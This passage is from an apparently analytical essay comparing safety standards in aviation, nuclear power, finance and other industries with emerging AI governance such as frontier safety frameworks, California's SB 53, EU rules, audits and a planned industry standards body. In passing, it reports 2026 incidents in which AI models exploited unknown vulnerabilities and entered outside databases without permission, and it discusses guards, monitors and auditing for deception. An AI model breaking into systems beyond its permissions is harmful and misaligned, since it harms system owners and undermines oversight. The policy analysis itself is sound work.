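The plan had an obvious gap because a diver opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific to pass protective suits to the astronauts, which let out some of the cabin air. Lifting the capsule onto a ship by crane with the crew sealed inside would have contained the air better, but NASA considered it too dangerous for them. NASA gave more weight to a fairly likely danger to three men than to a very unlikely danger to everyone else. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so nobody knows whether the quarantine would have worked,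 and NASA dropped it after Apollo 14.

### How much can the collection show?

Most of the rules in these studies followed a disaster or a scandal, with Apollo 11 the clearest exception. Canada and the United States tightened control of pathogens after terrorist incidents, and bankers acted after Herstatt Bank failed and again after the 2008 financial crisis. The stress-test study concluded that good AI legislation will probably also have to wait for a crisis.

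I would be cautious about that conclusion because of how the cases were selected. Disasters make standards famous, and people suggest famous standards when asked for examples. A standard that prevented the first accident would leave much less to write about. Karnofsky also picked cases for their similarity to AI and their high stakes. This was sensible if he wanted ideas, but it means we can't use the share of successes in the collection to estimate how often standards succeed.

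The authors didn't define success the same way either. Hadshar looked at how quickly laboratories fixed problems, Anderson-Samways and Acharya at licences and blocked experiments, and Stewart mainly at influence on buyers and later labels. If every author had also scored their standard on the same few questions, such as whether auditors were independent and whether harm fell relative to a comparison group, readers could at least check whether standards with independent auditors did better. Forty cases would still be too few to separate many causes, especially when their subjects overlap.

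The studies also varied in how much time and expertise went into them. Where the time is given, it ranges from 16 hours to six weeks. At least one contributor, Paul Rubinson, is a professional historian of nuclear weapons and science. Others were new to their subject, as Karnofsky had been with farm animals. I trust the newcomers' descriptions of how a standard works more than their judgments about whether it works, because the descriptions mostly come from official documents that anyone can check.

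Karnofsky says that most of the studies were paid for through the project, but some authors worked for free and others sent or adapted something they had written for another purpose. Jamie Harris, for example, had already written about Fair Trade when the call came out, and warned that he had focused on the movement more than on its standards. Some authors may also have kept their studies private, and readers can't tell whether those studies reached different conclusions.

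These weaknesses matter less for what Karnofsky called the problem that "we don't know what we don't know", because one case is enough to show that something can go wrong. Anyone designing a test for AI systems can learn from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that a company may pass a test easily because the tester stopped updating it.

Three of the contributors, Simpson, Ortega and Trager, later published the 2025 paper on voluntary schemes in aviation and nuclear power. It is probably the closest thing to a synthesis to come out of the collection, though it covers only two of the industries.

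## Do lessons from other industries carry over to AI?

A commenter on Karnofsky's 2023 call wanted studies of fields where people did not know how to verify safety when they wrote the standard. People in many industries broadly agree on what counts as safe, but AI experts disagree even about what evidence would show that a very capable system is safe.

A member of the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act replied that this was a smaller problem than it looked. If the committee's experts can't agree on any way to verify a type of system, the standard will include no way for that system to comply. Where the law requires compliance, a company can't sell such a system in the EU or let people there use it online. On this view, wildly unpredictable systems are the easiest to deal with, because experts soon agree that nobody can verify them.

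Another commenter, who had worked in medical robotics, described something similar there. Medical standards contain little about machine learning, so a company that uses it has to invent its own argument to convince the US regulator. Many companies avoid that risk by choosing designs that people already know how to check, such as those that keep the surgeon in control or use older kinds of software.

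But the committee member's reply works only if a regulator can keep the product off the market. If no leading AI company could meet a voluntary standard, none would sign up to it. The committee member also acknowledged that the AI Act gives companies other legal ways to sell a system that can't meet the standards, but said these still involve expert scrutiny.

When engineers couldn't show by testing that flight software was safe enough, the aviation industry wrote a standard for how they build it. A committee under pressure to let companies sell AI could also set rules for development instead of requiring proof by testing, but with checks that provide much less evidence of safety than aviation's.

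A ban on sales also leaves a company free to train the system and use it internally, where it could still cause harm or be stolen.

### What engineers usually know

Engineers who build things that must not fail usually start with a precise description of what the thing should do. For example, a sensor must report a measurement every few milliseconds, within a given margin of error and over a given range of temperatures. A bridge must not sway more than a certain distance under a given load and wind. They also understand why the design works, so they can predict how it will behave in conditions they can't test. When a test result differs from the prediction, they know they have missed something.

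Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone could do this for the systems AI companies hope to build. Suppose a company wants an AI system that can found and run a business by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a cloud-computing business, because such businesses did not exist yet. An AI system that could do what he did would be valuable because nobody would have to tell it what to do.

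Developers could instead specify only what the system must not do, as the law does for people. But they don't understand the system well enough to know that it will obey those prohibitions in untested situations.

Tests are also hard to interpret without an agreed definition of "unsafe". A tester who gets an AI model to explain how to make a nerve agent has clearly found a problem even without a standard, so it goes too far to say that testing a model is meaningless until someone has set a standard for its particular use. But finding no problems is much less informative when nobody has said which failures the test needed to rule out.

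Developers can test each AI system and fix its faults before building a more capable one, but this approach depends on tests that resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. A car that runs perfectly 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may still be dangerous at high speed in cold rain. Similarly, an AI system has few chances to do lasting damage in a test environment, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it does when it has more. Small steps don't remove this problem, just as seeing that a small nuclear bomb didn't set fire to the atmosphere would have been little evidence that one ten times the size wouldn't.

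AI also changes much faster than the products for which standards have worked best. The core text of the flight software standard hardly changed between 1992 and 2011, while AI companies may change a system several times a year. Standards usually spread the best companies' practices to the rest of an industry. This improves careless companies but does little to restrain the leading ones, which in AI build the systems that worry experts most.

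These arguments don't show that AI developers can ignore engineering. The builders of an instrument for a solar probe could test it against heat and radiation, but they couldn't test it in the Sun's outer atmosphere, where it had to work the first time. If an AI system could do irreversible damage the first time it acts freely, its developers need to understand it as deeply as those builders understood their instrument, however far they are from doing so. The specification might have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and nobody yet knows how to write or test such a specification. That difficulty is as much a reason not to build such systems yet as it is to doubt engineers' methods.

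Safety methods from other industries are easier to apply to the simple equipment around an AI system than to the system itself. Engineers can specify and test a switch that cuts the power to a data centre without understanding the AI system running inside. They know how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, but this is harder when the parts are copies of one model. Suppose each copy makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 1,000, and three copies vote on every task. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong on about three tasks in a million. If they share a flaw that makes them fail on the same tasks, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they probably share most of their flaws.

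### Guards and safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn against assuming that components fail independently, even when separate teams develop them. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they think AI developers could still learn a lot from the engineering of critical systems.

They divide that engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's environment, say what the system should do there, look for ways it could cause harm, and write safety requirements to prevent that harm. They then check that the requirements deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished system meets the specification and the safety requirements. In the eighth step, they write an assurance case (a broader term for a safety case), using the evidence to argue that the earlier steps were good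 enough.

Developers don't know in detail how a trained model works, so they struggle with the specification and the verification. The five steps before those are hard because a general-purpose model has no particular environment. The same model might draft emails in one product and help run a chemical plant in another, and the hazards have little in common. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave these steps to the companies that build products with the model. But they also want people who write AI safety commitments to work through some representative uses, including everyday ones, as well as the worst cases they can imagine.

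If AI developers skip those early steps, they skip the ones that have caused the most trouble in aviation, including on the 737 MAX.

When engineers can't verify a component, they can add a guard, a simpler component that monitors it and steps in when it leaves safe limits. For example, a guard can protect a nuclear reactor by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without tracking everything in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in the company and government AI frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weak tests and further training of the same model, an approach the researchers compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

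A guard is most useful when a result is easier to check than to produce. A few lines of code can stop an AI system from ordering more than the maximum dose of a drug, but no check that simple can determine whether an answer about virology would help a student or a terrorist. A company could use a second AI model to judge the answer, but then someone has to verify that model.

The reader who commented on Karnofsky's call also asked about standards that make companies supply their own evidence because no checklist would be enough. Safety cases do this. Suppose an AI company claims that its model won't help an amateur make a biological weapon, because 20 testers each spent a week trying to get such help and failed. The claim follows only if the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as the people who might misuse the model, and if nobody finds a better method later. A safety case has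 to state these assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge them.

Much of this reasoning is missing for AI. When flight software passes its coverage tests, engineers have a theory that lets them draw a useful conclusion, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby say AI evaluators need theories that take them "from something measured to something useful". Until evaluators have such theories, a safety case for a very capable model will mainly show where the argument fails, which is still useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow the model.

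A company that writes its own safety case will tend to look for evidence that it is right. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposed a stricter kind of case to counter this. In each step, if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The case's authors and reviewers also record their doubts, and the company has to answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. Companies already complained that safety cases were slow and expensive, but Bloomfield and Rushby argued that more rigour would make it easier to introduce new technology.

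A safety case also needs limits on where and how people will use the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, has a standard top-level claim that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". That scope is fairly easy to define for software that checks photographs of aircraft for damage, but much harder to define for a chatbot that people use for whatever they like.

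### Auditing AI companies

A safety case is reliable only if the company's evidence is. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check what frontier AI companies say about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computers, how it makes decisions and the systems it uses only internally.

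The proposal draws on food and product testing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, financial auditing, and penetration testing, in which companies pay experts to try to break into their computer systems. Several of its lessons come from failures. Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, and 39% of respondents in internal surveys had felt "undue pressure" from management. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron.

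Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit:

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | How well they could detect deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | One system's responses, plus a few internal documents | Hardly at all, because they mostly take the company's word |
| 2 | Months | Some of the inner workings of important systems, safety cases, incident records and staff | They could catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
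| 3 | Years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | They could catch most concealment |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | They aim to catch even active attempts to deceive them |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits; METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment in the methods.

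The levels describe how sure an auditor is, not how safe the company is. A level 4 auditor could be almost certain that a company had followed its own policy, even if the policy was too weak to prevent a disaster. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need good standards and strong incentives to follow them. The Gujarat experiment supports their point about incentives, because honest audits did little to change factories that had little to fear from the regulator.

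The experiment also supports their concern about who pays auditors. They want an urgent search for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, which could get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to want evidence from a trial, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

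Time is another difficulty. Outside evaluators of AI models rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days, while aviation certification takes months. The company may then change the system soon after the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which card payment certificates don't do.

Auditors in other industries have long experience checking whether companies do what they say. Much of that experience should carry over to AI, because checking who approved a release or whether a test took place requires little understanding of how a model works. Judging whether the test was good enough is harder, because AI auditors have nothing comparable to the century of research on foodborne illness that food inspectors can rely on.

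### Learning from nuclear weapons and reactors

Researchers have kept looking for lessons in other fields since Karnofsky's call. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew on nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Many proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most of the analyses also stressed how different AI is. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead its development, and governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

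Some of the works suggest controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, as governments control uranium. The comparison partly holds, because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. But chips don't give off radiation that inspectors could detect, and once somebody leaks a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the expensive training.

The works on domestic regulation were more optimistic. Some recommend making developers show that certain risks are below a preset limit, as nuclear regulators do. This would be harder for AI, because nuclear engineers can estimate many risks from records of how often pumps and valves fail, while AI developers have no such records for disasters that have never happened. Another suggestion, a system for reporting accidents and near misses, would be easier to copy because nobody has to calculate the risks beforehand.

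Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union rejected a US proposal for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Countries that are behind in AI might reject a similar plan for the same reason.

This is a fair defence of the comparison as a source of ideas. But if a nuclear policy is a model when the fields are similar and a warning when they aren't, no finding could count against making the comparison. Hatz also included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. People who had decided the comparison was useless would have had little reason to write such a work.

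### Who should test AI systems?

In one of the 43 works, Stein and colleagues (2024) examined high-risk industries to decide whether public or private bodies should evaluate AI. Hatz lists it among the works that favour a mix of the two. Under such a mix, private firms might audit companies' governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies run the most safety-critical tests on models.

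Brundage and colleagues also want public supervision but would leave most of the auditing to private firms. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors would prevent governments from having too much power over AI. Evidence from other industries can't settle this disagreement on its own. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, private inspectors spotted the decline first, but the managers kept their jobs until the government closed the plant.

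Microsoft has also published a series on testing in other fields, which includes Judge's account of bank stress tests. The series has a narrower subject than Karnofsky's, since he also wanted to know how standards spread and why companies follow them. Microsoft sells AI products and has a stake in how strictly governments test them, so there is reason to check which fields the series covers before drawing conclusions from it as a whole.

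### What disasters have in common

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. AUC is a common measure of model performance, and their main complaint is that AI developers treat good scores as proof of safety. They describe six problems that recur in disasters: misjudged risks, bad incentives, constant rushing, hostility to bad news, faith that safe parts make a safe system, and blaming the operator.

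Silicon Valley Bank is their example of hostility to bad news. The bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and its risk department responded by changing the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

One of their AI examples is a model that American hospitals and insurers could use to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from the cost of their past treatment. Black patients had spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. As with the 737 MAX, the error was in the developers' requirements, which the software met.

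The main cases are all disasters, so it is hard to tell how much each problem contributed. Many companies rush their work or discourage staff from reporting bad news without killing anyone. A comparison with similar organisations that avoided disaster would show whether these habits were less common there.

Kroll and colleagues write about AI systems in real settings such as hospitals, and they dismiss worries about hypothetical future inventions as a distraction. The researchers who doubt that engineering methods will transfer worry mostly about those inventions, so both groups could be right about the systems they have in mind. They would disagree about a company close to building a system that can act on its own for months, because its managers could learn little about what that system might do from past accidents involving hospital software.

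Managers at an AI company could use what Kroll and colleagues say about internal critics. Experiments have found that appointing someone to play devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the team sees it as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to the facts, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. An AI company can give its safety staff the power to stop a release without first working out how to verify a model.

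## How do current AI safety standards compare with those that worked?

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might commit to filtering the answers of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to protecting that model better against theft. The company tests each new model to find out whether it has any of these capabilities.

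Twenty companies have promised to publish a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen made the promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. A year and a half after the summit, 12 of the 20 (60%) had kept it. This figure excludes developers that never made the promise.

Some evidence suggests that companies act on their frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that recent models had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections. Anthropic applied such protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. But the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, and each company chose the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and interpreted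 the results.

A company can also change its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the pause will protect nobody. However, the leading companies are usually close together, so the condition for pausing may never be met. The condition also makes the decision depend partly on competitors' progress rather than only on how dangerous the model is, whereas the steamboat inspectors of 1852 had to reject a weak boiler even if a rival's boat had a worse one.

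Karnofsky had hoped that public commitments would be hard to back out of, so that the people who wrote a standard could later tighten it. Anthropic's change loosened its standard instead, and the fear of embarrassment did not prevent it. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules, complains more generally in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year.

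*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that frontier companies' new safety practices often don't match established risk management and may undermine it. In aviation, for instance, regulators decide how rare a catastrophic failure must be, and engineers then work out what each system must achieve. The capability thresholds in AI companies' frameworks specify when to add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Official standards don't fill this gap, because most of those for managing AI risks predate frontier AI and deal with systems that do one narrow job.

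### California makes the promises enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

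*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence, which the state can use to write better rules later. Since then, one of the writers has joined the California emergency office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

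California's SB 53 is a management-system standard, like the American rules for meat plants, and both let each company set its own limits. But food inspectors can sample the meat, while SB 53 doesn't give the state a team of inspectors to test models. It also doesn't require outside audits, only that companies describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI and to make sure it hears about enough of the serious incidents.

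The law defines a reportable incident mostly in terms of death, injury or a much higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into a database and nobody gets hurt, the company may not have to report it. Aviation learned a great deal from near misses.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, which Responsible Care's codes never were. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. The penalty is also small for a large company. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt it more.

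New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's law adds audits, which could show whether a company followed its framework. If the Gujarat experiment is a guide, how much those audits reveal will depend on who picks and pays the auditors.

### The EU's delays and Australia's plan

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable models and for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

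Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the models, published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they meet their legal duties under the Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, which gives it better means of checking than California has.

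For high-risk uses, the EU relies on technical standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Regulators will presume that a company that follows an approved standard complies with the matching part of the AI Act. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by spring 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. In July 2026 the EU postponed the legal duties. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 months and a year.

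When the European standards were late, lawmakers gave companies more time and let them keep selling. This weakens the argument from the member of the standards committee who expected the law to keep unverifiable systems off the market. The delay was due more to slow committees than to any proof that the systems were unverifiable, and companies fairly complained about having to meet requirements nobody had finished explaining. But lawmakers will probably face the same pressure to give companies more time if a future committee can't agree.

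Australia announced a stricter plan on 10 November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation
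- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt when the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise. This combination of outside evaluation and legal penalties is closer to aviation regulation than anything in California's law. But the government has not published a draft law, a start date, the size of the penalties or the threshold for which companies the law would cover.

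Australia hasn't said whether its plan will limit how officials can use the information in an incident report, although a government review released the same day as the plan recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Without such limits, a company may fear that an honest report will be used as evidence against it. Australia is also a fairly small market. The US could pressure foreign aviation regulators because their countries' airlines badly wanted to fly there, but an AI company might leave Australia rather than open its models to inspectors, especially if other countries don't require the same.

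### A brokers' regulator as a model for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported in *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* that he thought it could be a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulating industry body. He gave the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, as an example.

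FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members. It writes rules, examines brokerage firms' records, and can fine or expel a firm. Its power comes from the law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. An expelled firm can't keep trading for the public, the way a chemical company could stay in business after leaving Responsible Care. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal to the SEC if they think a penalty is unfair.

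Even with these powers, FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 its own review found that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before the government charged him. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. This research was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, whereas INPO does not publish its grades. Nobody knows how much worse the misconduct would have been without FINRA.

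Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held several working-group meetings from July onwards about creating an AI standards body, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading companies would have to create a standards body even if the US government didn't support it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

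Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the group's tentative name and explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but changed course because a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The report relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's statement confirms only a plan.

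The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to Prothom Alo, it would also turn the companies' existing promises into specific, testable requirements, and the companies were still discussing whether the body should test models itself. Making the promises testable would be an improvement, since Fenton and Neil's main complaint about software standards was that nobody could objectively check whether a developer had met them.

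The body's enforcement powers are unknown. If membership is voluntary and no regulator backs it, the body could expel a company but couldn't stop it from releasing a model. IATA has the same limitation with airlines, but its audit still matters because an airline that fails may lose its code-share partners. An AI standards body would need a similar penalty, such as cloud companies refusing to run models from nonmembers. But Google is both a cloud company and one of the founders, so a developer outside the group would have good reason to suspect its motives.

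### Why competition law makes oversight more important

Competitors who agree on when each may release a product risk breaking competition law, even if they do it for safety. FINRA has some protection from competition law because the SEC supervises it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their telephone lines to a Dallas dealer, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that he could sue under competition law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix brokers' commissions because the SEC had power over those commissions.

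The three AI companies may therefore have lost their best legal defence, as well as an enforcer, by giving up federal oversight. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards organisation can owe under competition law, but only if the organisation is open and balanced and allows appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. A body run by three competitors would struggle to meet the balance requirement. Including smaller developers, customers and independent researchers could help, but the steel companies in the *Allied Tube* case showed that open membership isn't enough by itself.

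Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors by raising the cost of compliance. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter that agrees with him, argues that companies that help define a rule can comply before it becomes law, while their competitors start from nothing. Companies in other industries have gained this kind of advantage, and Hydrolevel lost customers as a result. But the effect on competitors depends on who has to comply. SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it costs a start-up little. A private body could use the same threshold, though it would have less reason to.

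The newsletter also criticises the accord that six AI and chip companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team that checks the controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible. The text is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. AI Central says every signatory already had such controls. If so, the accord was fully adopted on the first day but changed very little, like the federal standard for stronger door locks, which American carmakers were already fitting.

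### Testing by permission

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if companies agree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but they point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

Outside testers' access to models became a problem in 2026. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's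 Gemini 4 Argon. Another government had objected, so the companies hadn't necessarily become less willing to let outsiders test their models. Airline auditors rarely face such objections.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The institute wants to work with developers on practices and controls for this stage, which could later become formal technical standards, but it isn't trying to make anything compulsory.

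Starting with good practice is sensible when nobody knows which controls work, and ASME's boiler code also began as voluntary guidance. But the code prevented few explosions in states that hadn't adopted it, except where manufacturers followed it anyway. The British government plans to put one AI safety practice into law by amending a cybersecurity bill to cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. American agencies have so far addressed the same problem with voluntary guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes its ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

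### Certificates and insurance

AI companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 that requires an organisation to have procedures for managing AI. Outside firms issue the certificates, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Business customers like such certificates because they are familiar from computer security, but the standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities.

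AIUC-1 is closer to the early work of Underwriters Laboratories. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published it in 2025 as a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, and offers insurance alongside the certificate. An insurer that pays when an agent gives a customer a wrong refund has a reason to find out which agents make such mistakes. Insurance has worked best for small, common losses like these.

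Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use ready-made clauses from Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. Frontier developers, like the factory owner, also can't lose more than their companies are worth, and an AI catastrophe could do far more damage than any of them could pay for.

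### The arrangements compared

The web certificate rules are in the first row of this table because they are among the best-enforced private standards discussed in earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What outsiders can verify | Who can punish | What buyers or insurers reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate rules | Certificate authorities and browser makers | Nearly every certificate, but not how authorities check applicants | Browser makers | Websites pay only for certificates that browsers accept |
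| Frontier safety frameworks | Each company | The published text, plus whatever the company shows them | Nobody, unless a law applies | Very little |
| SB 53 in California | Lawmakers set the duties, companies the safeguards | Published frameworks and model reports | The attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Very little |
| EU code for frontier models | Independent experts | The Commission can demand documents and access | The Commission, up to 3% of revenue | Very little |
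| EU standards for high-risk uses | CEN and CENELEC | Depends on the use; companies assess many systems themselves | National regulators, once the duties start | Buyers will look for the EU's compliance mark |
| Australia's plan | Government | Results of independent evaluations | A new regulator | Not announced |
| Planned industry body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided, perhaps through certified auditors | Undecided | Undecided |
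| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Unclear, because it names no auditors | Nobody | Very little |
| UK testing | The institute and each company | Whatever models the company shares | Nobody | Very little |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 | An ISO committee; a start-up | Certificates, and some test results | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate | Some customers ask for them; AIUC-1 comes with insurance |

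Current AI safety standards compare worst on commercial pressure to comply. Airlines, website owners and clothing factories followed private standards largely because they would otherwise have lost business, but no frontier AI developer is known to have lost a major customer for having a weak safety framework. Buyers may not be able to tell a weak framework from a strong one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) solved this problem for cars by rating their performance on each test as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

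Legal penalties could make up for missing market pressure, but most of those in the table are new or still planned. RAND studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, to find lessons for protecting AI systems. Its researchers doubted that self-regulation would be enough when companies are competing so hard. They also warned that very strict rules could shut out small firms and slow innovation.

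### Do they reduce harm?

Adoption is the only one of the five measures of success with good figures, and it is fairly high. Most leading Western developers have a framework, and California's SB 53 requires those large enough to be covered to have one.

Much less is known about compliance. Companies say when they apply stronger safeguards, but few outsiders can check whether the safeguards meet the framework. California will help a little by publishing anonymized summaries of the incident reports each year, starting in 2027. A low number of reports could mean that incidents are rare, that companies aren't reporting them, or that most fall outside the legal definition.

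Nobody has measured how AI companies' safety frameworks affect harm. Singer and colleagues describe incidents in 2026 in which AI models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission. Some of the companies involved had frameworks, so having one wasn't enough to prevent such incidents. Without the frameworks, there could have been many more incidents or the same number.

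It would take a long time to learn from the number of disasters whether AI safety standards work. Suppose AI would cause a catastrophe once every 20 years on average without standards, and standards halve that rate. The chance of going five years without a catastrophe would then rise from 78% to 88%. Since five years without one would be likely either way, they would provide almost no evidence about whether the standards worked.

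Comparing places with and without AI laws wouldn't help much either. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so people in a state with no AI law get whatever protection California's law provides. South Carolina benefited from other states' boiler laws in the same way. There are also too few frontier developers to compare companies just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold.

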